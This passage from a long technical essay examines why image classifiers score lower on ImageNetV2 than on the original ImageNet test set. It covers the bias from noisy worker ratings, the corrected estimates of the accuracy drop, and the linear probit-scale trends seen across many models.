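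Wrong labels are probably not the reason, because the researchers had checked the new images by hand, including those with low agreement. The width of the bins is a more plausible reason. Two images with frequencies of 0.41 and 0.59 fall in the same bin, so the new images could be concentrated near the bottom of each bin and the old ones near the top. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that this probably had little effect on average, because the mean frequencies of the two sets were close.

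The differences are largest in the middle bins, which may be a clue that errors in the ratings contribute to them. Ratings from ten workers are less precise for images with middling agreement. The standard error is about 16 percentage points for an image that half of all workers would select, but 9 points for one that 90% would select. This is only a clue, though, because accuracy on very easy images is usually high for any test set, which leaves less room for a difference there.

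### A still harder test set

Recht and colleagues conclude from the bins that they could build a new test set on which models would do even worse. Its images would still come from Flickr and have correct labels, and on average more than half the workers would have selected them. The new images in the 0.4 to 0.6 bin indicate how far accuracy could fall, since models scored about 30 points lower on them than on the original test set.

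The paper interprets this as a sign that models "still have difficulty generalizing from 'easy' to 'hard' images". That description would fit models that had learned only from easy images. But hard images are presumably not new to these models, because the original test set contains plenty of images with low agreement and the training images went through a similar selection process. One could even produce an accuracy drop without new photographs, by keeping only the original test images that about half the workers selected.

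A harder test set is therefore possible under either explanation, but "correctly labelled photographs from Flickr" is far too loose a description to determine how accurate a model should be.

### Two ways to resolve the puzzle

Perhaps the ratings are right and the new images differ from the old in a way that worker agreement does not capture. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, unusual poses and photo filters as possible differences, but leave testing them to future work. They also leave open whether people would find the new ImageNet images harder.

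Their manual review makes a crude version of these suggestions less likely. The reviewers rejected images that were wrong, blurry or heavily edited, and those in which the object of the right class was mostly hidden or small. They also tried to correct any visible difference between the sets, because they thought a drop caused by something like a surplus of black-and-white pictures would not be very interesting. Any remaining difference is probably subtle, or spread over many features.

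It could also come from overlapping classes, which worker agreement captures poorly. ImageNet has one class for "screen", defined as the display on the large end of a cathode-ray tube, and another for "monitor", defined as equipment for checking electronic transmissions. A photograph that fits both could have a selection frequency close to 1 and be included even in TopImages, but a model would still have to guess which of the two labels is marked correct.

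The other possibility is that the ratings are wrong. An average of 0.71 is surprisingly low for images that had all passed ImageNet's own vote, which suggests that some of the later workers were careless or understood the classes differently. Such errors would lower the ratings of both old and new images, so they wouldn't by themselves change which set is rated higher. But random errors can change it if the researchers use the same noisy ratings both to choose the new images and to check that they match the old ones. When Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh ratings from 40 workers per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for MatchedFrequency.

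## What re-measuring worker agreement shows

With the fresh ratings, average agreement on ImageNetV2 is 4.5 points lower than on the original test set, instead of 2 points higher. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the reversal to random error in the first ratings. Such errors normally cancel out in an average over thousands of images, but these did not because Recht and colleagues had used the same ratings to choose the new images.

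### How noisy ratings let in harder images

An image's true selection frequency, $s$, is the share of all possible workers who would select it. An estimate from ten workers can be higher or lower than $s$.

Suppose that seven out of ten workers select a certain photograph from the Flickr candidates, and seven out of ten also select a certain photograph from the original test set. The candidates are raw search results, and many of them would appeal to few workers. A candidate with a score of 0.7 is therefore more likely to be a worse image that got lucky than a better one that got unlucky. The original photograph comes from a set that ImageNet's workers had already filtered, so its score of 0.7 is more likely to be too low. Bayes' rule puts this as

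$$p(s \mid \text{score } 0.7) \;\propto\; p(s)\cdot p(\text{score } 0.7 \mid s)$$

The last factor is the same for both photographs, but $p(s)$, which describes how common each true frequency is in the photograph's source, differs.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the pile B coins that matched pile A by landing heads every time, which about one fair coin in 1,024 will do. The kept coins look like rigged ones, but ten more flips would give about five heads each. Rechecking the first ten flips can't reveal the mistake, because the coins were chosen for those results. Recht and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked their matching by comparing averages, 0.73 and 0.71, of the same ratings they had used to do the matching.

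A simple model shows how large the effect can be. It uses beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Suppose the true frequencies of the candidates follow Beta($a$, $b$) and those of the original images follow Beta($a+1$, $b$), which has more of its weight near 1. Each of $n$ workers selects an image with probability $s$. The matching step then accepts candidates in such proportions that their scores have the same distribution as the scores of the original images. With unlimited workers, the true frequencies would match too. With $n$ workers, the true frequencies of the accepted images follow a mixture:

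$$\frac{n}{n+a+b}\,\text{Beta}(a+1,\,b) \;+\; \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\,\text{Beta}(a,\,b)$$

It is as if the matching had worked perfectly for a share $n/(n+a+b)$ of the images and had drawn the rest at random from the unfiltered candidates.

The mixture follows from the acceptance rule. In this model, a candidate that $k$ workers selected gets in with probability proportional to $k+a$. An image with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ selections on average, so its overall chance is proportional to $ns+a$. The term $ns$ favours better images in the right proportion, while the constant $a$ adds the same amount for every image, however bad.

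Take $a=b=2$ and ten workers. The candidates have a mean true frequency of 0.5, and the original images have a mean of 0.6, which is the target. The matched set gives these means weights of 4/14 and 10/14, so its mean true frequency is 0.571, even though its average in the same ten ratings is exactly 0.6. A candidate with a true frequency of 0.9 should be nine times as likely to be included as one with 0.1, but the actual ratio is 11 to 3. An image selected by seven of the ten workers has an expected true frequency of 0.643 if it is a candidate and 0.667 if it is an original.

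| Workers per image | Share that behaves as intended | True mean of the matched set (target 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 0.591 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.600 |

Real selection frequencies don't follow such simple curves, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. But the direction of the effect depends on little more than the candidates being worse overall than the original images, as one would expect of unfiltered search results.

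### Forty workers per image

To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected new ratings for all of ImageNetV2 and a subset of the original test set, using Recht and colleagues' code and instructions. Forty workers judged each grid of 48 pictures, which contained ten original images of a class, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr results and six controls from other classes. The averages of 85.2% and 80.7% each have a margin of error of 0.1 points. Nobody had used these ratings to choose images, so both averages are unbiased estimates.

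Both figures are well above the earlier ones, probably because the second study's workers were more careful. The researchers paid at least 20 cents per grid instead of 10, shuffled the images for each worker and admitted only workers whose employers had accepted at least 95% of their past tasks. Such screening matters on Mechanical Turk. The paper cites a study by Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti in which 16.4% of unscreened workers claimed to have had a fatal heart attack, compared with 0.4% of screened ones. The new grids also held more pictures that belonged to the class, which may have encouraged workers to select more.

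These changes could have created the gap between the test sets only if they affected old and new images differently. That seems unlikely, since the workers did not know which set an image came from. When the researchers discarded the answers of workers who seemed careless, the gap only changed from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

### Signs of the bias in the first ratings

The researchers also looked for the bias in Recht and colleagues' own data, where differences in pay or screening can't affect the result. In one check, they deliberately made the ratings noisier by using between five and ten workers per image, then reweighted the full pool of Flickr candidates so that its scores matched those of the original test set. Without reweighting, models were 20.8 points less accurate on the candidates than on the original set. Matching with five workers reduced the gap to 14 points, and matching with ten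 to about 12. The gap was still shrinking at ten workers, so more ratings would presumably have reduced it further.

As another check, they repeated the matching using five ratings per candidate and set the rest aside. The matched images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the five ratings used to choose them, the same as the original set, but 0.69 in the ratings set aside. This is the same effect as in the coin example, although the shortfall is only about half as large as the one in the new ratings.

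In the last check, the researchers used four spare ratings per candidate to build an easier pool from the candidates that at least two of the four workers had selected. They then used five other ratings to match both the full pool and the easier one to the original test set. The two resulting sets had average scores within 0.2 points of each other, but models scored 62% on the set from the full pool and about 3 points higher on the set from the easier pool. If the matching had worked as intended, accuracy should not have depended on the pool. This is strong evidence that the matching failed, because the extra filter used only workers' votes, and it is hard to see how it could have raised accuracy except by raising true selection frequencies.

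So the bias was present in the original study, but with only ten ratings per image, these checks can't show how much of the accuracy drop it caused. Engstrom and colleagues argue that a large correction is at least plausible, because adding workers shrinks the gap about twice as much in the original study's data as in theirs. The comparison is loose because the original study's data start from the raw candidates, while theirs start from the already matched ImageNetV2.

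### Estimating what is left of the drop

The next step is to translate the difference in selection frequency into accuracy. If $a_2(s)$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with true frequency $s$, and $p_1(s)$ describes how common that frequency is in the original test set, the selection-adjusted accuracy is

$$A_{\text{adj}} = \int_0^1 a_2(s)\,p_1(s)\,ds$$

This is the mixed quantity from the two-part split of the accuracy drop, with true selection frequency as the measure of difficulty. Subtracting it from the model's original accuracy gives the part of the drop that selection frequency does not explain. Engstrom and colleagues did this for more than 100 public networks, whose accuracy fell by 11.7 points on average. Since nobody can observe $s$ directly, they estimated the result in three ways.

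| Method | Points explained by selection frequency | Points left over |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 11.7 |
| Direct, with 40 ratings per image | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Parametric model | 8.1 | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The direct method uses the observed scores as if they were the true frequencies. It groups images by the number of selections they received, from 0 to 40, which gives 41 groups. The researchers computed a model's accuracy on the ImageNetV2 images in each group, then averaged the results, weighting each group by the fraction of original test images that belong to it.

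This method requires no assumptions about the shape of any curve, but it also treats images with equal scores as equally difficult, which is a mistake. Chance puts some fairly easy images in the low-scoring groups, raising the accuracy there, and some harder ones in the high-scoring groups, lowering it. This makes the relation between agreement and accuracy look weaker than it is, so the correction is too small. The remaining gap falls from 8.5 points with five of the new ratings per image to 7.3 with ten and 5.7 with all 40.

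The jackknife, a standard statistical technique, estimates the value this series would approach as the number of ratings grew. It leaves out one rating at a time, repeats the calculation with the other 39 and compares the average result with the result from all 40. If the bias has the form $c/n$, going from 40 ratings to 39 increases it by $c/(40 \times 39)$. Multiplying this increase by 39 gives $c/40$, the bias that remains with 40 ratings.

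The resulting correction of 1.1 points depends on a difference of only about 0.03 points, which is how much the gap changes with one rating more or less. It also depends on the bias shrinking in proportion to $1/n$. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the estimates and found a nearly straight line that was slightly steeper towards large $n$, so the jackknife probably still leaves the gap too large.

The parametric model is meant to avoid the bias by describing the noise explicitly. It treats each worker's decision as an independent coin flip that comes up "select" with probability $s$, the image's true selection frequency. For each test set, the researchers assumed that these frequencies follow a blend of three beta distributions, which has eight adjustable numbers, and looked for the blend that made the observed scores most likely. They then fitted a smooth curve for accuracy as a function of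 true frequency, choosing the one that, after adding the coin-flip noise, best reproduced how often models were right at each observed score. They combined this curve with the original set's fitted frequencies to get the selection-adjusted accuracy.

The risk is that the assumed shapes are wrong. The researchers got similar results when they used fewer than half of the workers and when they gave the model more than four times as many adjustable parameters, so the exact blend of beta distributions seems to matter little. But all these versions treat workers' answers as independent coin flips, so their similar results are no evidence for that assumption.

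The three estimates use the same ratings, so they do not independently confirm one another. The direct method corrects too little, for a known reason. The jackknife removes most of the bias that the direct method leaves but probably still corrects too little, and the parametric model corrects somewhat more. A remaining drop of 3 to 5 points seems a fair reading, with 3.6 as the best single estimate.

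### What the 8 points mean

On that estimate, harder examples account for about 70% of the accuracy drop. ImageNetV2 has more images on which workers disagree, and models were already worse at such images. Differences in difficulty also partly explain why, within the five bins, models did worse on new images than on old ones with the same measured agreement. Equal scores from ten workers did not mean equal true frequencies, so some of the apparent failure to extrapolate came from the new images being harder.

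A correction of 8 points is large for a difference of 4.5 points in average selection frequency. If accuracy rose in a straight line with frequency, even from 0% on images that nobody selects to 100% on images that everybody selects, a 4.5-point difference would lower accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Accuracy must therefore rise very steeply over some range of frequencies in which the two sets differ, probably near the top of the scale, where much of both test sets lies according to the fitted model.

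Engstrom and colleagues note that the correction depends on the whole distribution of frequencies, not only the averages. The direct method already gives 6 points, so the steep rise is not just a product of their model. But because of the rise, the exact figure depends on fine distinctions between images that nearly every worker would select. Forty ratings don't separate a true frequency of 0.95 from one of 0.98 very well.

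It is also not entirely clear what selection frequency measures. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a counterpart to ImageNet by searching the captions in LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images. Images of the same class varied more in the new dataset than in ImageNet. Among the three versions of ImageNetV2, those with lower selection frequencies resembled the new dataset more closely. They attribute this to people favouring typical examples of a class when they choose images by looking at them.

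Low agreement may therefore mark unusual images as well as confusing ones. The 8 points are still attributed to harder examples, because the original test set also contains images with low agreement. But some of those points may come from photographs that are rare in the training data, which is close to the extrapolation explanation.

The choice of weights for the split also matters a little. If models do especially badly on new images with low agreement, some of that weakness counts towards the 8 points. Weighting the split the other way would require the corresponding accuracy curve for the original test set, which the published estimates don't include.

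### What the remaining points may contain

By this analysis, poor extrapolation explains at most 3.6 points of the drop, subject to the uncertainty in that estimate. Some of those points may come from adaptive overfitting instead.

Engstrom and colleagues name two further biases that may contribute to the remaining gap. One arises because some workers select images more readily than others, whatever the picture shows. The coin-flip model leaves out this difference, and the researchers expect that accounting for it would explain more of the gap.

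How much more is unclear. If each image had its own random draw of workers, generous and sparing workers would average out, and the number of selections would still behave like a series of identical coin flips. The concern matters if the draws were not independent, and in the first study they were not entirely independent, because 5.6% of the ratings came from a worker rating the same image more than once.

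The other bias arises because workers judged the original images in two periods. The first workers judged them for ImageNet by the criteria of the time, and later workers judged them again, years afterwards, for the comparison with ImageNetV2. Only the later workers judged the new images. Suppose the early workers tended to reject photographs of toy sharks and the later ones tended to accept them. An old and a new image of a shark could then have the same selection frequency among the later workers, but the new one would be more likely to show a toy.

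Collecting more ratings would not fix this, because today's workers would apply their own criteria to both sets. The old images would still be easier in a way the ratings do not measure, and the formula would attribute the difference to poor extrapolation. Engstrom and colleagues see no way to correct for this difference without knowing more about how both groups of workers made their decisions.

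Both biases would make the remainder look larger than it should. If they are substantial, poor extrapolation accounts for less than 3.6 points.

### The corrected slope

The correction also affects the case against adaptive overfitting, which rested partly on a slope greater than 1. For the networks in the later study, the slope was 1.13 ± 0.05 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it. The points still lie close to a straight line, but they no longer show that models gain more accuracy on the new images than on the old.

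The change makes sense if weaker models lose more accuracy on difficult images than stronger ones do. Extra difficult images in a test set would then widen the gaps between models, and removing them would narrow the gaps again. The networks range from 63.1% to 85.5% on the original test set. If the two slopes are accurate, the correction adds about 2.7 points more to the weakest model's accuracy than to the strongest's. On this explanation, the additional progress on ImageNetV2 came largely from its mix of images.

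Overfitting that builds up from one generation of models to the next would push the slope below 1, and the corrected slope is 1.01. But its margin of error now extends down to 0.92, and at that value nearly 2 of the 22 points between the weakest and the strongest network would not carry over to new images. The uncorrected slope had excluded even this much overfitting. The corrected slope still gives no evidence of overfitting, but it is no longer the positive evidence against it that the uncorrected slope seemed to be, although the results from Kaggle competitions and from the held-out training images don't depend on the slope.

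The correction strengthens the case against a large effect from overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount. Such overfitting could in principle have explained the whole drop of nearly 12 points. Now it can explain at most the part that remains after the correction, and other causes may account for some of that.

### Replies and later work

Recht, Schmidt and Shankar, three of the four researchers who built ImageNetV2, also co-wrote *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The paper argues that an ideal classifier should do equally well on both test sets because people do. This works as a reply to Engstrom and colleagues because, even if selection frequency explained the entire drop, models would still lose accuracy on a change of images that hardly affects people. The argument is compatible with the finding that most of the drop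 comes from the mix of images.

Later papers seem to repeat the 3.6-point figure without re-estimating it. Anzaku et al. (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, cite it and mention models' uncertainty about their predictions and the number of images in each set with more than one valid label as other possible contributors. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) adds the conjecture that the date of the photographs matters, since some of the new ones date from years when photo-sharing apps were growing quickly.

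*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* supports the suggestion about multiple labels. It reports that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels, compared with about 16% of the original images. When any valid label counted as correct, 78 of the 315 networks had an accuracy gap of less than 1 percentage point between the two test sets.

The contrast between 48% and 16% is probably exaggerated, because the labels for the two sets come from different annotation projects, and annotators in one may have added labels more readily than those in the other. The paper cites Shankar and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 images from each set and found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. The same problem affects the narrower accuracy gap, because a model's answer is more likely to count as correct on ImageNetV2 if annotators added labels more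 readily there.

One also cannot subtract this effect from the 3.6 points, because some of it may already be part of the 8 points. An image with several objects may also have a low selection frequency, for instance if workers overlook the smaller object. Measuring the overlap between the two explanations would require labels from a single project for both test sets and a repeat of the selection-frequency correction with every valid label counted as correct.

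## What the straight-line pattern across models can show

Classifiers' accuracies on the two test sets fall closest to a straight line on the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Miller, Taori and colleagues fitted such a line to 219 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and got an $R^2$ of 0.996, so the line explains 99.6% of the variation in the transformed ImageNetV2 accuracies.

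A pattern this regular suggests a simple cause. One possible cause is a larger share of hard images in the new test sets, and Recht and colleagues worked out how this could produce the line.

### Skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues suppose that every image has a difficulty $\tau$ and every classifier a skill $s$. A classifier labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and 84% when skill is one unit higher. They also assume that the difficulties of the images in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

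A classifier's accuracy is the average of $\Phi(s-\tau)$ over all images. To calculate it, note that $\Phi(s-\tau)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is at most $s-\tau$, or in other words that $Z+\tau$ is at most $s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is again normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

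The probit scale undoes $\Phi$ and leaves the fraction inside the brackets, which I'll call $z$ in the formulas below. Take two test sets with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. Eliminating the skill $s$ from the two fractions gives

$$z_{\text{new}} = u\,z_{\text{orig}} + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

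All classifiers then lie on one line, whatever their skill. The slope $u$ depends on how much difficulty varies within each test set. If it varies equally in both, the slope is 1, and every classifier's accuracy drops by the same amount on the probit scale.

A single shift of −0.35 reproduces the published accuracies fairly well:

| Model | Original (%) | Original (probit) | After the shift | Predicted ImageNetV2 (%) | Observed (%) |
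|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 0.16 | −0.19 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Best Fisher vector model | 35.1 | −0.38 | −0.73 | 23.2 | 24.1 |

The value −0.35 comes from these same accuracies, so the fit is not an independent test. Still, shifting by this single value comes within 1.4 points of the measured accuracy for models that range from 35% to 83%. The assumption of equal spread also seems roughly right. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to 50 ImageNet networks from a public library and found a slope of 0.946 and an offset of −0.309. Their line gives 72.2% for PNASNet and 43.9% for AlexNet, both closer to the measured values than the simple shift, but its 25.1% for the Fisher vector model is slightly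 too high.

Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration and warn against treating it as the true explanation. The normal curves make the algebra easy, but other S-shaped curves would work too. One also can't work out the difficulties from the plot, because a line gives only a slope and an intercept, and many combinations of means and variances produce the same line.

### Why better models lose fewer points

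The shift is the same for every classifier in the table, but the predicted drop is 10.3 points for PNASNet and 13.9 for AlexNet because $\Phi$ is steepest around 50% and flattens towards 0 and 100%. A shift of −0.35 lowers accuracy most when the original accuracy is about 57%, close to AlexNet's. It would lower an accuracy of 90% by 7.6 points and one of 95% by only 4.8. A very skilled classifier gets most images right by a wide margin, so making them somewhat harder changes few of its answers.

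A shrinking drop therefore does not necessarily mean that newer models are more robust. In this calculation, newer models differ from older ones only in having more skill, yet from AlexNet to PNASNet the predicted accuracy rises by 30.0 points on the new images and 26.4 on the old. That is a slope of 1.14 in ordinary percentages, close to the 1.11 that Recht and colleagues found. The result is also consistent with the slope falling to 1.01 after the correction for selection frequency.

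The Fisher vector results support using the probit scale. These models are much less accurate than AlexNet but lost fewer percentage points. The straight line fitted to raw percentages predicts 18.8% accuracy on the new test set for the best of them, which is more than 5 points too low.

Whether better models cope better with the new images also depends on the measure. PNASNet's errors rose from 17.1% of images to 27.8%, an increase of 63%, while AlexNet's rose by 29%. On CIFAR-10.1, the choice of scale even reverses the comparison. The slope was 1.69 in ordinary percentages, which suggested that the accuracy drop shrinks quickly as models improve, but Baek and colleagues' slope on the probit scale is 0.842. In terms of skill and difficulty, a slope below 1 means that difficulty varies more among the new images than among the old.

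### Poor extrapolation can give the same line

Suppose the new images are no harder than the old ones, but every classifier has less skill on them, by an amount $c$, because they differ in kind from the training images. The chance of a right answer becomes $\Phi(s-c-\tau)$. Adding $c$ to the difficulty of every image would give the same expression. The −0.35 in the table could therefore be either a loss of skill or an increase in difficulty, and no set of overall accuracies could distinguish the two.

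Even if some classifiers lose more skill than others, the points still form a line, with a different slope, as long as the loss grows or shrinks in proportion to skill. The line is evidence against a failure that varies haphazardly from one classifier to the next. That is only a weak objection to the extrapolation explanation, because standard ImageNet classifiers all learned from the same 1.2 million photographs and could easily share the same gaps in what they learned.

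Real data from CIFAR-10 show that two very different changes to a test set can produce almost the same line. One test set adds artificial fog to the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, which changes their look but not the mix of objects, poses and labels. Miller and colleagues still found a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 across 790 models. In Baek and colleagues' fits, the line for fog has a slope of 0.834 and an offset of −0.228. For CIFAR-10.1, whose pictures are new but have no fog, the values are 0.842 and −0.216. A network with 90% accuracy on the original pictures should score about 80% on the foggy ones and 81% on CIFAR-10.1.

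Many kinds of model fall on these lines. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, including nearest-neighbour methods and random forests as well as neural networks. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of CIFAR-10, models stayed on the line when the researchers stopped training early, changed the settings or used as little as 1% of the training data. This is consistent with both explanations. Poor extrapolation remains possible because more pictures from the same source may raise a model's skill without showing it any new kind of picture.

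### Deriving the line without a scale of difficulty

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, build on the earlier finding that classifiers make similar mistakes. For each pair among 66 of Recht and colleagues' models, they measured how often the weaker model was right on an original test image and the stronger one was wrong. This share was always below 9%, and below 5% for 76% of the pairs. This means the stronger model mostly classifies correctly the images that the weaker one does, plus some others.

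Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that a weaker one does. Then the weakest alone fails on one tenth of the images, and the strongest alone succeeds on another tenth. If each of these groups makes up 12% of a new test set, the three classifiers still fall on a line when new accuracy is plotted against old. If one group grows to 13% and the other shrinks to 7%, the middle classifier ends up 3 points off the line through the other two.

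So the argument also needs a limit on how unevenly such groups can change. For any three classifiers, there are six ways that some can be right and others wrong about an image. Mania and Sra compared how common each pattern was in the two test sets for every possible trio, a total of 274,560 comparisons. The share in ImageNetV2 was always between 69% and 138% of the original share, give or take less than 1 percentage point. If three classifiers are perfectly ordered and have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, this guarantees that the middle one is at most 5.5 points off the line. If the ordering can have exceptions on up to 5% of images, the bound is 8.4 points. Moving the line towards the middle classifier halves both figures.

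Neither condition alone guarantees a straight line. The accuracies of three perfectly ordered classifiers could go from 60%, 70% and 80% to 50%, 90% and 90% if the test set changed enough. If the classifiers instead made their mistakes independently, a change as small as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 could take the same starting accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%.

Their conditions place no limit on images that all three classifiers get right or all three get wrong, because a change in those moves every classifier's accuracy equally. If a test set of 10,000 images had 1,000 that every classifier gets right, and these were replaced with 1,000 that every classifier gets wrong, every classifier would lose 10 points and the line would stay as straight as before. The new images could be cluttered photographs of a familiar kind or unlike anything in the training data. The two explanations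 differ on what causes this shared loss, but the loss doesn't affect whether the points line up.

Mania and Sra's analysis also weakens the case for normally distributed difficulties. A straight line fitted to ordinary percentages is off by up to 4.4 points for some models, compared with at most 1.0 for a line on the probit scale. But a line in ordinary percentages that bends once, near the weaker models, fits almost as well as the probit line, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 against 0.998. The probit scale may fit well because it follows a gentle curve that other assumptions would also produce.

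Miller and colleagues derive a line from the data themselves, in a simplified problem with two classes. Each image is a point in a space with very many dimensions. One class scatters around a centre $m$ and the other around $-m$, with the same amount of noise in every direction. In the new data, the centre moves to $\alpha m + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the noise grows by a factor $\gamma$. A linear classifier looks at the data along one direction of its own. In a space with so many dimensions, that direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to $\Delta$, so the random part of the move hardly affects its answers. What remains is

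$$z_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, z_{\text{orig}}$$

This line has no offset, since a classifier that guesses between two classes scores 50% on both sets. The lines for ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 are offset, so the theory gives a reason for a linear pattern but doesn't predict where the measured lines fall.

It is also consistent with both explanations. Let $\alpha$ be 0.7 and $\gamma$ be 1. If $\beta$ is zero, the classes have moved closer together, and no classifier could separate them as well as before. If $\beta$ is large enough, the classes are as far apart as before, but they are now separated partly by a cue that the training data lacked. A classifier trained on the new data could use this cue to regain the original accuracy, while the old classifiers ignore it. The old classifiers lie on practically the same line in both cases.

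### How difficulty looks image by image

If difficulty is a property of images, different classifiers should fail on the same ones. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Trivial or impossible*, using the original test set and 13 variants of one network, ResNet-18, that differed in such things as architecture, training procedure and random starting values. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the images were equally difficult and the networks, which averaged 69% accuracy, made mistakes independently, all 13 would be right on only about 0.8% of the images and all 13 would be wrong on practically none.

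The researchers repeated the test with 11 far more varied models, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. They found that 46.0% of images were "trivial" (at most one model got them wrong) and 11.5% were "impossible" (at most one model got them right). Label errors explained only a small part of this. Many pairs of models agreed on the remaining images hardly more often than expected by chance.

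The skill-and-difficulty model fits these figures surprisingly well. If the 13 networks are equally skilled, difficulties must have a spread $\sigma$ of about 2.9 for all 13 to get the same 48.2% of images right. The model then predicts that all 13 get the same 14.1% or so wrong, which is almost exactly the observed share. With that spread, and if the drop is entirely due to harder images, a shift of −0.35 means that the average ImageNetV2 image is about as difficult as one at the 64th percentile of difficulty in the original test set.

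People can see some of this difficulty. When participants saw a trivial and an impossible image, they picked the one that is easier for networks 81.4% of the time. In a second experiment, the networks' average accuracy was 61% on images that observers called normally presented and 34% on images they called very odd. Accuracy was also lower on images with no clear main object. A larger share of odd or cluttered pictures in ImageNetV2 would therefore lower accuracy, whether or not the training data contain enough of them.

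A single scale of difficulty is still too simple. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) prove that such a scale implies both that a more skilled classifier has a better chance on every image and that all classifiers rank images in the same order. They also show that real networks violate the first implication. They followed networks through training and recorded how the chance of a right answer on each image changed as overall accuracy rose. The chance rose with accuracy on many images, but on a noticeable share it fell for at least part of the way.

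One such image is labeled "Dalmatian" but also contains a football. Weak networks predict the dog, while stronger ones predict the ball and are marked wrong. Ambiguous labels explain some of these reversals, but not all. The model of Recht and colleagues can therefore describe averages over thousands of images well and still be wrong about many individual images.

Kaplun and colleagues also sorted the images in several test sets by these patterns. Both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 had many images on which a network's chance of success closely followed its overall accuracy. Such images were much rarer in sets of drawings, sketches and deliberately selected failures. This is only mild evidence that ImageNetV2 resembles the original, because unfamiliar images can produce the familiar patterns too. For example, a shed painted like a school bus counted as easy.

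### Where the line breaks

Reversals of this kind can break the straight-line pattern completely. Kaplun and colleagues searched CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, for pictures on which ResNet-18 networks got worse as their CIFAR-10 accuracy improved. They kept the 100 most extreme in each class and called the result CIFAR-10-Neg. As a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on these pictures falls by about 20 percentage points. The same happened with DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the pictures.

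The labels are probably right, because the researchers kept only pictures that a version of CLIP classified correctly. Networks pretrained on ImageNet improved on CIFAR-10-Neg as they improved on CIFAR-10. Some networks can therefore make progress on these pictures, and the trouble seems to lie in what standard networks learn from CIFAR-10 alone. This possibility became visible only when results departed from the straight line.

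The straight-line pattern also fails on data that nobody selected to break it. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the task is to detect tumours in samples from a hospital not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Differences in staining and imaging evidently lowered accuracy for some models and not others. The extrapolation failure differs between models with the same original accuracy, which a uniform increase in difficulty couldn't produce.

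Their theory suggests that one condition for a line is that the noise keeps its shape. They tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The trend was weak when the noise varied independently from pixel to pixel, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, and much stronger when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. The absence of a line can therefore be evidence of how the images changed, but it doesn't by itself measure how much of the drop is due to extrapolation.

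Baek and colleagues found a way to check for a line without labels. They measured agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. Where accuracies lie on a line, agreements do too, with nearly the same slope and offset. On Camelyon17 and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, both linear trends were weak. The match in slope and offset holds only for neural networks, and on CIFAR-10.2 the two slopes differed by more than chance would explain.

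For ImageNetV2, the slope for agreement was 0.972 and the offset was −0.274, so two networks that agree on 80% of the original images should agree on only about 71% of the new ones. Agreement doesn't depend on the labels, so the drop in accuracy can't be entirely due to differences in how ImageNetV2's makers labelled the same sort of photograph, and something about the images must have changed. Either a harder mix of images or unfamiliar kinds of image could explain the lower agreement.

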